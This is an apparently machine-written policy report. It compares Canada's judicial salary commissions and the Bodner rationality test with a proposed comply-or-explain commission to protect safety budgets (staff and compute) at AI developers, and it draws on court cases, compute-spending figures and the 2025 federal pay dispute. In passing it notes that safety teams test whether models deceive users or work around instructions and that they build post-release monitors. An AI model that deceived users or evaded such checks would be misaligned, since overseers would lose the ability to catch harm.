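# Canada's judicial salary commissions as a model for protecting safety budgets at AI developers

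## Why judges' pay in Canada is compared with safety budgets at AI developers

In Canada, an independent commission reviews judges' salaries every few years and recommends what the government should pay. The government must either follow the recommendation or give reasons for departing from it, a type of rule known as "comply or explain". Canada's version is demanding because a court can review those reasons and rule against the government if they are inadequate.

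Canada has judicial salary commissions because judges regularly rule for or against the government, which also pays them. Safety staff at a developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, also depend for funding on an organization that their work may displease. Their job is to find out how the company's models could cause harm and to prevent that harm, and their findings can delay a product launch or send a model back for more training. Yet the company that wants the launch also sets the safety budget, which is the staff, money and compute (processing capacity, usually counted in chips or chip-hours) for this work. The comparison is used to consider whether the Canadian remedy could also keep a developer from cutting its safety budget when commercial priorities shift.

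### The pay cuts of the 1990s

In 1993 and 1994, three provinces cut the salaries of the judges in their provincial courts, which handle most criminal cases. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the resulting lawsuits in *Reference re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court* (1997), which also sets out the facts. Prince Edward Island, trying to reduce its deficit, cut the pay of its judges and others on the public payroll by 7.5 percent in May 1994. The province had only three such judges, each earning $98,243. Defendants began to argue that the court could not be independent of a government that had just cut its judges' pay, and the court adjourned more than 70 cases so that the question could go to a higher court.

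Alberta cut judges' pay by 5 percent, through a 3.1 percent salary reduction and five days of unpaid leave. A youth court judge protested by announcing that he would not sit. On 30 April 1994 the premier, Ralph Klein, told a radio interviewer that a judge who would not go back to work should be "very, very quickly fired". According to the legal scholar Renke (1998), in *The Independence and Impartiality of Provincial Court Judges*, Klein added that a government with the power to hire should also have the power to fire, but wrote to the province's chief judge on 4 May that people had misinterpreted him and that he respected the courts' independence. Three people facing unrelated charges (a prohibited weapon, an assault, drunk driving) challenged the independence of the court that was to try them, and the Supreme Court thought Klein's remark had largely prompted the challenges.

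Manitoba cut its judges' pay by 3.8 percent in the 1993–94 financial year, bypassing the salary commission it already had. Unlike the other two provinces, it also used pay to put pressure on its judges. The government and the judges had been working towards a joint recommendation on pay, and the government threatened to abandon it when the judges would not promise to refrain from suing over the cut. Justice La Forest disagreed with his colleagues about the need for commissions but agreed that this threat was unconstitutional.

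In the other two cases, Prince Edward Island and Alberta, La Forest saw no evidence that the governments had meant to influence anyone. Chief Justice Lamer, writing for the majority, thought that general cuts like theirs would probably have been justifiable if a commission had considered them first, but none had. The majority therefore found the cuts unconstitutional in all three provinces because of how the governments had made them. It based this on the possibility of manipulation and on how the cuts would look to a reasonable outsider, without finding that every government had manipulated its judges. A version of the rule for AI developers would likewise apply without proof of bad faith.

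### What financial security protects, and for whom

Canadian law divides judicial independence into three parts. Security of tenure means a government can remove a judge only for good cause and after an inquiry. Administrative independence gives the courts control over matters such as which judge hears a case and when the court sits. Financial security means the law establishes a judge's right to a salary, and the government cannot interfere with that right in a way that affects the judge's independence.

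Before 1997, the courts had explained financial security mainly as a protection for the individual judge. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada extended it to the judiciary as a whole, which must be free, and appear free, from "political interference through economic manipulation". Cutting pay is the obvious way for a government to put pressure on judges, but the majority recognized that raising it can do so too. A salary freeze can also put pressure on them, because rising prices reduce the real value of their pay without an announced cut.

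Judges' financial security protects their independence, which in turn supports public confidence in impartial courts and the rule of law. Lamer called the benefit to judges themselves "purely secondary", and La Forest made the same point in his dissent when he wrote that the guarantee exists for the judged. The principle applies to AI developers with little adjustment. A protected safety budget would make life easier for safety researchers, but its purpose would be to protect people outside the company whom a dangerous model could hurt.

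Renke sets out a fairness objection to exempting judges from pay cuts, which is that when public money runs short, some other group has to bear the judges' share of the loss as well as its own. A developer's product engineers could object in the same way if the safety team's budget were untouchable in a bad year. Canada's answer was to leave judges' pay open to cuts and protect the process by which a government makes them. Under the same model, a commission can hear the engineers' objection and recommend a cut to the safety budget if it finds them right. A fixed quota, which reserves a set share or amount for safety with no power to depart from it, doesn't allow for this.

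### What a safety team does, and why it needs compute

Some safety staff at AI developers test a new model before release to see whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives users or works around its instructions. Others build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and systems that monitor the model after release. A third group does research, for example on training methods that make a model behave more reliably or on ways to interpret what happens inside it.

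Nearly all safety work requires running models, often very large ones. A test for dangerous abilities may put a model through thousands of long tasks. A research experiment may require training several versions of a model that differ in one respect and comparing how they behave. Researchers without chips can read old transcripts and plan experiments, but they can do little else. Headcount alone is therefore a poor measure of a safety budget, because a developer could keep every safety researcher on the payroll and still halt most of their work by limiting their access to chips.

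In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, and notes that a unit given to one is lost to the other two. Gan quotes the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and adds that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

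Suppose a safety team has reserved two thousand chips for three weeks to test a model. In the first week, the sales department signs a large customer who needs capacity immediately. In the second, a training run falls behind schedule, and its managers ask for any spare chips. Each request is reasonable on its own, and no one has decided to cut safety, but the test ends up with four days of compute. Staff are as easy to divert, because an engineer who can build a test for dangerous behaviour can also repair a product that is about to launch.

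A company's growth can shrink a fixed safety budget relative to its other spending, much as inflation erodes a frozen salary. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent the year before. If the safety budget stayed the same in dollars over those two years, it would fall to a third of its former share of compute spending. Whether that matters depends on whether the risks grow with compute, which a commission would have to judge.

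### The argument in four premises

The case for moving the Canadian rule to AI developers is an argument by analogy. It runs as follows:

1. The funded body checks the funder.
2. The funder gains by squeezing the funded body.
3. Outsiders cannot see the squeeze.
4. A published reason would expose the squeeze or deter it.

If all four premises hold for developers as they do for governments, a developer that had to respond to an independent recommendation on its safety budget, and publish a reason for every departure from it, should make fewer cuts for purely commercial reasons. Each premise can fail separately, and some are more secure than others.

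Judges and AI safety teams both check the bodies that fund them, and this is clearest in the courts. The state prosecutes almost every criminal case that a provincial court hears, so the court's judges regularly rule on the government's conduct. A safety team has a similar function, because it judges its employer's work, but its power is less like a court's. It works inside the company, and managers can reject its findings unless the company has given it a veto.

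An AI developer has, if anything, more to gain from cutting its safety budget than a province had from cutting judges' pay. A province saved little on a handful of judges, and the Supreme Court was worried about the influence it could gain over their rulings. A developer gains compute it can use the same day. Gan models a developer in a period of rapid AI progress that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research. Giving the whole safety share to customers would increase their compute by a ninth. Raising the safety share to about 15 percent without slowing capability research would mean reducing the customers' share to 35 percent, and they would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the period. In the model, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. The risk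 figures are Gan's assumptions and should be given little weight, but the trade-off between safety research and customer services doesn't depend on them. Neither does Gan's result that safety research generally does more good early, because what it teaches protects everything that comes after. A developer that takes compute from safety research in spring and returns it in autumn has therefore probably not made up for the loss.

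Safety budgets face commercial pressure whether demand is strong or weak, because chips are scarce when demand is high and money is scarce when it falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's commitments to cloud providers are fixed while its customers can leave, so a slowdown would squeeze its margins hard. Industry insiders who spoke to Mills (2026), for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, doubted that the race for AI supremacy could be reconciled with safety at all. If they are right, a duty to give reasons offers safety budgets little protection against that pressure.

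Outsiders could see the cuts to Canadian judges' pay, but they usually cannot see a cut to an AI developer's safety budget. In Canada, anyone could read the statute or regulation and work out the percentage, and only the motive was in doubt. La Forest based his dissent on this, arguing that a reasonable, informed person could tell an ordinary saving from an attempt at pressure, so the constitution did not require a commission. Epoch AI has broken down spending at three AI companies, the only ones for which it found enough data. Its categories are research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, and none is specific to safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate out staff either. Anthropic's own filing adds only a little detail. Gan calculates from it that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest includes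 safety work, along with model development, internal use and free users.

Even a team's existence can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have no good way to settle the matter. La Forest's informed observer could do without a commission in the Canadian cases, but would have too little information here. A published account is therefore needed more at a developer than it was in the provinces, but it is also harder to check.

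The argument depends most on its last premise, that a published reason would expose or deter a squeeze, and that premise has the least support so far. A reason can expose a squeeze only if it is specific enough for someone to check against the facts. It can deter one only if giving a poor reason has consequences for the developer, which requires a reviewer with the power to find the reason inadequate and send the decision back. In Canada a court does this, but no court has that task for a developer's internal budget. Without such a reviewer, a company could give "changed business needs" as its reason and reveal nothing.

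### Whether anyone has proposed this

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for a comply-or-explain commission on safety budgets. The closest proposals Gan lists are about how much should go to safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one safety programme in 2023. In Gan's account, none of these includes an independent body to revisit the figure or a duty to justify departing from it.

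The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning their own safety-focused standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The idea is related to protecting safety budgets, but a standards body could tell developers which tests to run and still leave open how many people and chips each company sets aside to run them.

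This report therefore adapts the Canadian model part by part. It borrows the commission, the power to depart from the commission's recommendation, the written reason, which is fixed when the decision is made and can be checked later, and the reviewer. It applies these to safety budgets at AI developers, which are harder to measure than salaries.

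## How a Canadian salary commission works, and when a government may depart from it

When the Supreme Court struck down the three pay cuts in 1997, it also set out the procedure governments have had to follow since.

### Three rules on judges' pay

The Supreme Court of Canada set three rules for judges' pay, including salaries, pensions and other benefits. A government may not change judges' pay until a commission has considered the change, judges may not negotiate it with the government, and it may not fall below the minimum that a judge's office requires.

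A government has to go to the commission before cutting judges' pay, even when it is cutting pay across the whole public sector. Chief Justice Lamer allowed an exception for a dire financial emergency and gave the outbreak of war and pending bankruptcy as examples. An ordinary deficit, like Prince Edward Island's, isn't enough.

Lamer gave two reasons for the ban on negotiation. First, pay from public funds is a political matter, so judges who bargain over it enter politics. Second, they would be bargaining with a litigant, because the government prosecutes the cases they hear. An observer might suspect a judge of favouring the prosecution to win a raise, or of ruling against it to apply pressure. Judges may still tell the government that they think their pay is too low, and they may negotiate the design of the commission itself, as Ontario's judges did. Lamer admitted that the ban puts judges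 at a disadvantage compared with other public employees and called any lost pay "a price that must be paid". The commission partly makes up for this by giving judges a place to raise concerns they would otherwise have raised in negotiations.

This rule would be the hardest of the three to apply inside a company, because a safety team argues with other teams over chips and engineers every week and could hardly do its work if it had to stop.

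Lamer didn't say what the minimum salary is, because nobody had argued that pay in the three provinces was close to it. In its 2025 response to a commission's report, the Government of Canada noted that the courts had still not defined it. The minimum is meant to keep judges from being paid so little that they might be tempted, or seem to be tempted, to rule for whoever could increase their income. It doesn't exempt them from austerity. Lamer thought nothing would harm the courts' reputation more than a belief that judges were not sharing the burden in hard times.

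### Who sits on a commission, and what it must do

Commissions must be independent, objective and effective. Lamer defined each term and left the rest of the design to the provinces.

A commission is independent if its members serve fixed terms and no single branch of government controls all the appointments. Lamer settled for having both politicians and judges choose the members. He had considered excluding both groups from the appointments, but then whoever made the appointments would also have to be independent, and so would whoever had appointed them.

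Under the Government of Canada's *Judges Act* (1985), the federal commission has three members. The judges nominate one, the minister of justice nominates another, and those two nominate the chair. The cabinet formally appoints all three for four years and can remove them only for cause. They can serve one further term if the same people nominate them again. All three must be present for a quorum. The government pays two thirds of the legal costs that the judges' representatives incur in arguing before the commission, and 95 percent for representatives of associate judges, who sit in the Federal Court and the Tax Court.

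To be objective, a commission must work from criteria, not political convenience. Lamer recommended listing the criteria in law but didn't require it. The Government of Canada's amended *Judges Act* (2023) requires the federal commission to consider the economy and the government's finances, the role of financial security in judicial independence, and the need to attract outstanding candidates. The commission may add any other objective criterion it thinks relevant. New Brunswick's list also includes what judges earn elsewhere in Canada and fairness to other people on the public payroll.

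The commission must give both sides a fair hearing, and its report must explain and justify what it recommends. New Brunswick's 1998 commission, for example, recommended raising judges' salaries from $100,000 to about $142,000 over two years. Its main reasons were that the judges' work had changed dramatically and that the existing pay did not attract enough good candidates. A government that disagrees with a report like this can respond to its specific claims, by disputing the change in workload or showing that good lawyers are applying.

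Each commission normally starts from the last one's report. If the earlier commission was thorough and little has changed since, small adjustments may be enough. If the new commission thinks its predecessors set pay at the wrong level, it may review the whole question.

Lamer considered effectiveness the most important of the three requirements. For a commission to be effective, the government must wait for its report before changing judges' pay. The commission must also meet regularly, even when the government has proposed no change, because a government could otherwise let inflation erode their pay. Lamer suggested every three to five years. Finally, the report must have a "meaningful effect" on what judges earn, a phrase that governments and judges were still arguing over eight years later.

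### The federal timetable

The federal commission begins an inquiry on 1 June every four years, counting from 2020, and has nine months to report to the minister of justice. The minister must put the report before both houses of Parliament within their next ten sitting days, and a committee of each house may then hold hearings on it. The minister must respond within four months of receiving the report and, if the response requires a change in the law, introduce a bill within a reasonable period. Only Parliament can set the pay of federally appointed judges, so a recommendation the government accepts still has no effect until Parliament enacts it.

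If everyone keeps to these dates, the government responds within thirteen months of the inquiry's start. The commission can postpone the start if the minister and the judges agree, and the cabinet can give the commission more time to report if the commission asks. The section of the Act that sets the timetable has no provision for extending the government's four months to respond. The 2024 commission convened on 11 October, more than four months after the date in the Act. It reported on 11 July 2025, and one of its three recommendations was that the government appoint commissioners before the next inquiry is due to start.

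Between inquiries, judges' salaries rise every April in line with a wage index, by up to 7 percent a year, so a government can't freeze their pay by doing nothing for four years. According to the Government of Canada, the index has risen faster than the cost of living in most years. If a question can't wait, the minister can refer it to the commission at any time and set a deadline after consulting the commission.

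A four-year cycle suits salaries, which change slowly, but it would be far too long for compute at an AI developer. OpenAI expected its compute spending to triple in one year, and a recommendation made at the start of such a year could be out of date by the end.

### Why the government has the last word

Lamer decided against making a commission's recommendations binding because elected legislatures, and governments acting through them, are responsible for deciding how to spend public money. A province can still choose to make them binding. In 1997, Ontario law required the government to carry out the commission's report within 60 days. In British Columbia and Newfoundland, the recommendations took effect unless the legislature voted to reject or amend them.

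The constitution requires less than this, but Lamer ruled that it isn't enough to put a report before a legislature that can ignore it, roughly as Manitoba did. At a minimum, the government must respond formally to the report within a set time and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Lamer based this duty on public confidence. If a government overrides a body that exists to protect judicial independence and gives no reasons, people may conclude that it is indifferent or hostile to that independence.

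The disagreement over "meaningful effect" reached the Supreme Court in 2004. Some of the judges' associations argued that a report the government could reject had no meaningful effect. Several attorneys general replied that the phrase required only an open process of recommendation and response, in which a government could depart from the report for a rational reason. The court agreed with the attorneys general in 2005.

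A salary commission differs from both binding arbitration and ordinary consultation. In binding arbitration, an employer and a union that can't agree put their cases to an arbitrator, whose award settles the matter. A salary commission also hears two sides, but its job is to work out the right pay for a judge, and it can consider any relevant issue to do so. Its report doesn't settle judges' pay until the government acts. In an ordinary consultation, a public body can collect opinions and then carry on as planned. A government that treated a commission's report this way would probably lose in court.

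For an AI developer, this arrangement would leave the final decision on the safety budget with the company's managers. The argument for this differs somewhat from the one for governments, since managers are not elected and don't spend public money. But managers, unlike a commission, are accountable for whether the company can pay its bills.

### What the government's reasons must contain

The Law Commission of Canada's *Setting Judicial Compensation* (1999), a collection of papers from a meeting of judges, officials and scholars, describes the 1997 ruling as "not altogether clear on a number of points". By January 1998 the Supreme Court had already received a request to clarify parts of the ruling. Commissions worked well enough at the federal level and in some provinces, but other provinces routinely rejected the commissions' reports, and judges there sued.

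The Supreme Court of Canada heard cases from New Brunswick, Ontario, Alberta and Quebec together and decided them in *Provincial Court Judges' Assn. (New Brunswick) v. New Brunswick (Minister of Justice)* (2005). The judgment is better known as *Bodner v. Alberta*, after the Alberta case, which justices of the peace had brought. The nine judges were unanimous. Paragraphs 19 to 44 explain what a government's response must contain and what a court can do about a bad one.

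Suppose a commission recommends raising judges' salaries by $20,000, but the government wants to raise them by $5,000.

The government must say which recommendations it rejects and how far it is departing from each, and its reasons must show that it has taken the commission's work into account. The court held that the government can't simply state that it disagrees or that judges' current salaries are adequate.

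The government also can't just repeat what it told the commission. If it argued at the hearing that the province couldn't afford a large raise, and the commission dealt with that argument in its report, the government has to answer what the commission wrote. Otherwise the government could write its response before the commission met, and the hearing would make no difference.

Under paragraph 39, however, the government can give different weight to factors the commission has already considered, provided it has legitimate reasons for doing so. Before 2005, some people thought this was not allowed. For example, the commission might have relied mainly on what lawyers earn in private practice, while the government thinks the pay of senior public servants is a better guide. The government must also explain why it has chosen a particular comparison.

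It can be hard to tell whether a government is reweighing the factors, which is allowed, or merely repeating its earlier arguments. A government that still thinks the province is short of money will naturally reuse some of the same figures. The test seems to be whether it engages with the commission's reasoning. It could write that the commission relied on a forecast of rising tax revenue, that the last three such forecasts were too high, and that it therefore gives this one less weight. This would be a reply to the report even though it supports the government's original position.

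A government may also rely on new facts. If a large employer closes after the commission has reported and tax revenue falls, the government can give this as a reason for a smaller raise. It can also check the commission's figures and calculate what the recommendations would cost. The federal government relied on new facts, among other reasons, when it declined a recommended raise in 2025. It rejected the commission's suggestion that a material change in the economy might call for sending the matter back to the commission first. Allowing new facts is useful, but it weakens the process because neither the commission nor the judges get a chance to question them before the government acts. A developer would have many more occasions to cite new facts, since a new customer or a rival's product launch can change its plans within days.

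The government's response must contain all its reasons and the facts behind them. If the judges sue, the government can't add new reasons in court. It can supply evidence that it studied the report in good faith and more detail about facts it has already given, such as economic data or actuarial calculations. In the example, a government that had relied only on falling revenue could show the court its revenue figures, but it couldn't argue for the first time that its judges already earned more than judges in neighbouring provinces.

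### How a court tests the reasons

A court reviewing the government's response applies a standard that Lamer called "simple rationality". It doesn't decide what judges should earn. The Supreme Court of Canada later explained that "simple" only confirms that rationality is the whole test.

A government that departs from a salary recommendation needs a reason connected with the public interest and a reasonable basis in fact. Purely political or discriminatory reasons don't qualify. Lamer explained this standard by comparing it with the stricter one that applies when a government limits a right in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. There, the government must have an important objective and show that its measure is rationally connected to that objective, restricts the right as little as reasonably possible, and has benefits that outweigh the harm to the right. A government that departs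 from a salary recommendation doesn't have to show that it chose the least harmful option, or even a good one.

A pay cut that applies to almost everyone on the public payroll is rational on its face, because it is usually meant to carry out the government's wider financial plans. A government that cuts only judges' pay must give a fuller explanation. Under the same approach, a developer could fairly easily defend a 10 percent cut to every department, including safety. It would find it harder to defend moving chips from a safety test to a paying customer, because the safety team would lose capacity while another part of the business gained it.

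Paragraph 31 of the 2005 judgment sets out the questions a court must ask, now known as the Bodner test:

1. Has the government given a legitimate reason for departing from the recommendation?
2. Do its reasons rest on a reasonable factual foundation?
3. Looking at the matter as a whole, has the government respected the commission process, and has the process protected judicial independence and kept politics out of judges' pay?

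On the first question, the court rejects reasons that are improper or too thin to count. For the second, the court borrowed its method from a 1976 case about whether high inflation had justified federal wage and price controls. The court checks that the government actually gave these facts as its basis, then asks whether it was rational to rely on them. The government doesn't have to prove there was an emergency. Judges are meant to defer to the government at this stage because it is responsible for the province's finances and knows them better than they do.

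The third question was new in 2005. It can help a government, because a court should not intervene over one doubtful reason if the others are sound and the process as a whole has worked. It can also count against a government whose reasons each look acceptable but whose conduct shows it never took the commission seriously.

A government's published reasons may also differ from its real ones. Judges in British Columbia and Nova Scotia asked to see the confidential cabinet papers behind their governments' responses, and lower courts in both provinces ordered their release. On appeal, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Provincial Court Judges' Association of British Columbia* (2020), and in a companion ruling on Nova Scotia, that such papers should usually stay confidential. Anyone who wants one must first show some basis for believing it may contain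 evidence that the government failed to meet the *Bodner* requirements. A judge then reads the document in private to see whether it would help the challenge. Even if it would, the government can withhold it when the public interest in confidentiality outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

The legal blog Administrative Law Matters describes the outcomes of the two cases in *Judicial Review, Judicial Independence and Cabinet Confidentiality* (2020). The British Columbia judges pointed to a ruling against their government from about a decade earlier, which was not evidence about the current government, and they got no documents. The Nova Scotia judges had better grounds, because their government's response had been highly critical of the commission. They obtained parts of a paper in which the attorney general warned the cabinet that if it accepted the recommendations, people would criticize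 it for not using its power to reject or change them. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for the court, called this "hardly a rational basis" for departing from the recommendations.

If a court could never see such papers, it could judge whether a government's stated reason was sound, but it would find it much harder to tell whether that reason was the real one. A reviewer of safety budgets would have the same difficulty without a developer's internal messages and planning documents, so it would need some power to obtain them.

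### What happens when the government loses

A government that fails the Bodner test has violated judicial independence, but the judges don't automatically get their raise. The court normally sends the decision back to the government to reconsider. If the commission caused the problem, the court can send the matter back to the commission instead, and if that commission is no longer active, the government must appoint a new one. Under paragraph 44 of Bodner, courts should avoid ordering a government to follow the recommendations unless the law that set up the commission gives them that option. Law360 Canada reports a typical outcome from British Columbia, where Justice Neena Sharma found that the legislature's decision to overrule a commission did not meet the test and sent it back.

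Courts show this restraint because the commission's job is to review the facts and the legislature's is to allocate the money. A court that set the salary itself would take over both jobs, and judges would be deciding what judges earn. The drawback is that a government can lose in court, reconsider, and arrive at the same figure with better reasons.

The courts deal more firmly with a government that bypasses the commission. In 1997, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Manitoba's 3.8 percent cut and told the province that it had to go to its commission first if it still wanted the cut. The court also ordered the province to pay a 3 percent raise that the legislature had approved in 1992. It found Alberta's regulation invalid too, but suspended that part of its ruling for a year because of what the province had to do to comply.

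Courts therefore strike down a pay cut if the government skipped the commission, but a government that consulted it and gave poor reasons usually just has to write better ones. That delay can favour the government when it has refused a raise, because judges stay on the old salary while it reconsiders, although a later decision can still give them back pay. A safety team can't recover lost time so easily. If a developer takes away the team's chips in March and a reviewer sends the decision back in September, the model the team was supposed to test may already be on sale.

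### La Forest's dissent and the "fourth branch" objection

Justice La Forest agreed with much of the 1997 ruling. He accepted that governments may raise, cut or freeze judges' pay, that judges need financial protection as a group, and that their pay must not fall below a minimum. He didn't accept that the constitution requires a commission, or that it forbids judges and governments from discussing pay. He thought both rules might be good policy, but he thought legislatures should decide whether to adopt them.

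La Forest began with the text of the Charter, which promises an independent tribunal to anyone charged with an offence. He read this as entitling the accused to as much independence as a fair trial needs, not to the best arrangement anyone can design. The court itself had written in *Valente* (1985) that a pay committee was not essential. La Forest objected that by requiring commissions anyway, the majority was in effect adding a new provision to the constitution and creating "a virtual fourth branch of government" to police relations between judges and politicians.

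He preferred to let the courts review changes in pay directly, with closer scrutiny for the more suspicious ones. A change that affected everyone on the public payroll equally would almost always be constitutional. A raise for judges alone would need a closer look, and a cut for judges alone would get the closest. He also thought the majority had exaggerated the danger of pay talks. Judges have no union or bargaining power, so he saw little risk that they would trade their independence for money.

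Lamer replied that the court's remark in *Valente* was not binding precedent. Ontario already had a commission when the case arose there, so the court hadn't needed to decide whether the constitution required one.

Lamer's reasons also contain a reply to the "fourth branch" objection, though readers have to piece it together from several passages. The commission only makes recommendations, the legislature keeps its power over public money, and each province can design its own commission. Lamer even described commissions as "merely a means to that end" and allowed governments to replace them with another institution that was also independent, objective and effective. This reply is fairly convincing, because a body that meets every few years to give advice it can't enforce has little in common with a branch of government.

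Another of La Forest's objections, about cuts affecting the whole public sector, is harder to dismiss. Lamer had accepted that such cuts are rational on their face. La Forest replied that a government making one could set up a commission, receive its report and effectively ignore it, which he called "a triumph of form over substance". By Lamer's own account, Prince Edward Island could probably have made the same cut against a commission's advice.

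Lamer argued that even a general cut can affect how people see the courts. If judges lose the same share of pay as civil servants, they may look like ordinary government employees, and if the government spares them, people may suspect a secret deal. In either case, a commission gives the government an independent assessment to point to. La Forest disagreed, because the court had held in *Valente* that treating judges like civil servants for pensions and other benefits did not compromise their independence.

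By 2005, experience had given some support to La Forest's doubts. The court acknowledged that the hopes behind the commissions "remain unfulfilled" and that in some provinces they had made relations between judges and governments worse. It kept the commissions, confirmed that governments could reject their advice, and explained what an acceptable reason for doing so must contain.

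## How governments have used the power to refuse

In 2005, the Supreme Court said its hopes for the commissions had not been fulfilled. It was deciding cases from four provinces, and judges lost in three of them. The court let New Brunswick refuse to raise judges' salaries to about $142,000, let Ontario refuse to improve judges' pensions, and let Alberta pay its justices of the peace less than their commission had recommended. Quebec lost because its government had mostly repeated what it told the commission and had not answered the commission's reasons. Six years earlier, Alberta's Court of Appeal had ruled against the province over the pay of its provincial court judges.

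No one appears to have published a count of the recommendations that provinces have accepted, varied and refused since 1997. Court cases are a skewed sample, because judges have nothing to sue over when a government accepts the commission's recommendations.

In a later case, British Columbia raised judges' pay by less than the commission had recommended. The commission had also recommended reimbursing the judges' legal costs, and in July 2020 the province offered a smaller amount. According to a case summary from the Supreme Court of Canada, the judge who first heard the challenge found that the province had rejected the recommendation on costs arbitrarily. She also thought its "collective bargaining mentality" showed a lack of respect for the process. The Court of Appeal reviewed her ruling, and the judges then applied to the Supreme Court. A developer's finance department could easily treat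 a commission's figure as a starting point for negotiation in the same way.

### Ottawa's record before 2025

The federal government has mostly accepted reports that cost it little. The Judicial Compensation and Benefits Commission's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists six earlier federal reports, the first from 2000, and notes that judges' salaries have risen only with the wage index since the 2004 commission. In submissions to the commission, the Government of Canada (2023) noted that it had decided to implement all of the 2021 commission's recommendations. But Schmitz's *Federal judges say they'll take Ottawa to court* (2025) explains that the 2021 commission had recommended no salary increase beyond indexing.

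The judges say in their lawsuit that a commission recommended more than indexing only one other time in the past 20 years, according to *Judges sue federal government for rejecting judicial pay increase* (Mach, 2025). The government also refused that 2008 recommendation, citing the financial crisis.

In the same 2023 submissions, the federal government argued that it could not reopen a recommendation it had already accepted unless a court found that the process had failed. A similar rule would matter as much at an AI developer as the duty to give reasons, because a company could accept a safety budget in January, when it has spare chips, and want to withdraw it in June.

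### The refusal of 3 November 2025

In July 2025, the commission recommended raising most federal judges' salaries by $28,000 on top of indexing, backdated to April 2024. This 7 percent raise would have made the salary $424,700 from that date instead of $396,700. The judges had asked for $60,000. The government had proposed nothing beyond indexing, and wanted to cap that at 14 percent over four years. All three commissioners agreed on the recommendation, including Graham Flack, the government's nominee.

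The government refused the raise on 3 November, the day before it published its budget, but it dropped the cap. The report therefore had some effect, by preserving the judges' protection against a period of fast wage growth.

On 3 December, the Canadian Superior Courts Judges Association, which represents most of the roughly 1,200 federally appointed judges, asked the Federal Court to set the refusal aside. The Federal Court's associate judges, who manage cases and hear smaller trials, filed their own challenge. No group of judges had taken Ottawa to court over pay since the federal commissions began in 1999. Nardi (2025) reports in *Judges sue federal government over decision to refuse $28,000 raise* that the association's application claims "none of the three reasons" the government gave was legitimate and factually sound. The government's response lists four issues, but one concerns only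 the associate judges.

### Tariffs and defence spending

The Government of Canada first pointed to the economy. Growth had slowed from an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second half of 2024 to 0.2 percent in the first half of 2025, largely because of American tariffs. Unemployment had risen by half a percentage point since January, to 7.1 percent in August. Canada had also promised its NATO allies to spend more on defence, which added $9 billion to its spending that year alone.

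Saving public money in a downturn is a legitimate reason under the Bodner test. The judges' objection concerns the test's second question, which is about facts. They argue that the government could rely only on economic deterioration that came after the commission's report of 11 July, and that several of the circumstances it cited were older. The defence commitments did predate the report, since the prime minister announced them on 9 and 25 June.

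The government's response describes the rule on new facts in two ways. It quotes the Supreme Court's sentence from 2005, which covers a fact that arises "after the release of the commission's report", but elsewhere it describes the rule more loosely, as covering changes since the commission received its evidence. The commission held its hearings in February, so the June announcements would count as new under the looser version but not under the quoted sentence. Most of the economic slowdown happened before the report, but the second quarter had ended only eleven days before its release, and the August unemployment rate was plainly new.

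The commission declined to base its advice on a bad scenario that "has not yet crystallized". The commission thought the government should send the matter back if conditions changed materially and it was considering, for example, pay restraint across the public sector. Both sides could then make their case again. The government replied that a commission can take submissions only during a formal inquiry, which the minister would have to start and which would then have to run its course.

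That describes the procedure correctly, but the minister sets the deadline for a special inquiry, so Ottawa could have asked for a short one. Ottawa did not ask, and nothing in the 2005 judgment required it to, so the judges first saw the argument about defence spending in the refusal.

The judges also point out that the government didn't freeze public servants' pay. It was preparing to cut 40,000 public service jobs, but the judges argue in their lawsuit that it should have explained why it treated them differently from public servants. One federal judge, speaking anonymously to Schmitz, suggested that only a government-wide freeze could justify setting aside a recommendation. The Supreme Court has never required that. The judges' pay wasn't frozen either, since indexing raised it by 4.6 percent in April 2025, to $414,900.

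The November response did not include the cost of the raise. In its court defence, the government put it at almost $321 million over six years (Schmitz, 2026, *Carney government says judicial pay hikes it rejected would cost*). A $28,000 raise for 1,200 judges comes to about $202 million over that period. The rest presumably comes from indexing of the raise, pensions, and the larger increases for chief justices and associate judges.

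The cost estimate probably counts as permitted detail and not as a new reason, because the government had already said in its response that judges' pay could not be a source of new spending. By that estimate, refusing the raise saved only about $54 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the extra $9 billion for defence. A government can rationally turn down many small requests at once, but it can hardly claim that this raise by itself would have kept Canada from meeting its NATO commitments.

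### Two yardsticks for a judge's salary

Federal commissions compare judges' pay with that of two groups. The first is deputy ministers at the third of four levels (DM-3), who are among Canada's most senior civil servants. The second is well-paid lawyers in private practice, from whom the government recruits many judges.

The government relied on the comparison with the DM-3 benchmark. In 2011, judges earned 7.3 percent less than the benchmark, and the commission of the time said this gap tested the limits of "rough equivalence". By April 2025, they earned 2.3 percent more. The 2025 commission agreed that rough equivalence was the right standard but recommended a raise that would have put judges about 9.5 percent ahead. The government said these two positions were difficult to reconcile. This is its best argument, because the commission had accepted the standard itself.

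The judges rely on the second comparison, for which this commission had better data than earlier ones. Earlier commissions had tax data only for unincorporated self-employed lawyers, but many lawyers receive their income through a professional corporation. Between 2022 and 2024, the government and the judges jointly obtained the missing data, which the judges say showed that past commissions had significantly underestimated what lawyers earn. For 2022, the commission put a judge's combined salary and pension at $499,120 and the private lawyers' figure at $739,352, 48 percent more.

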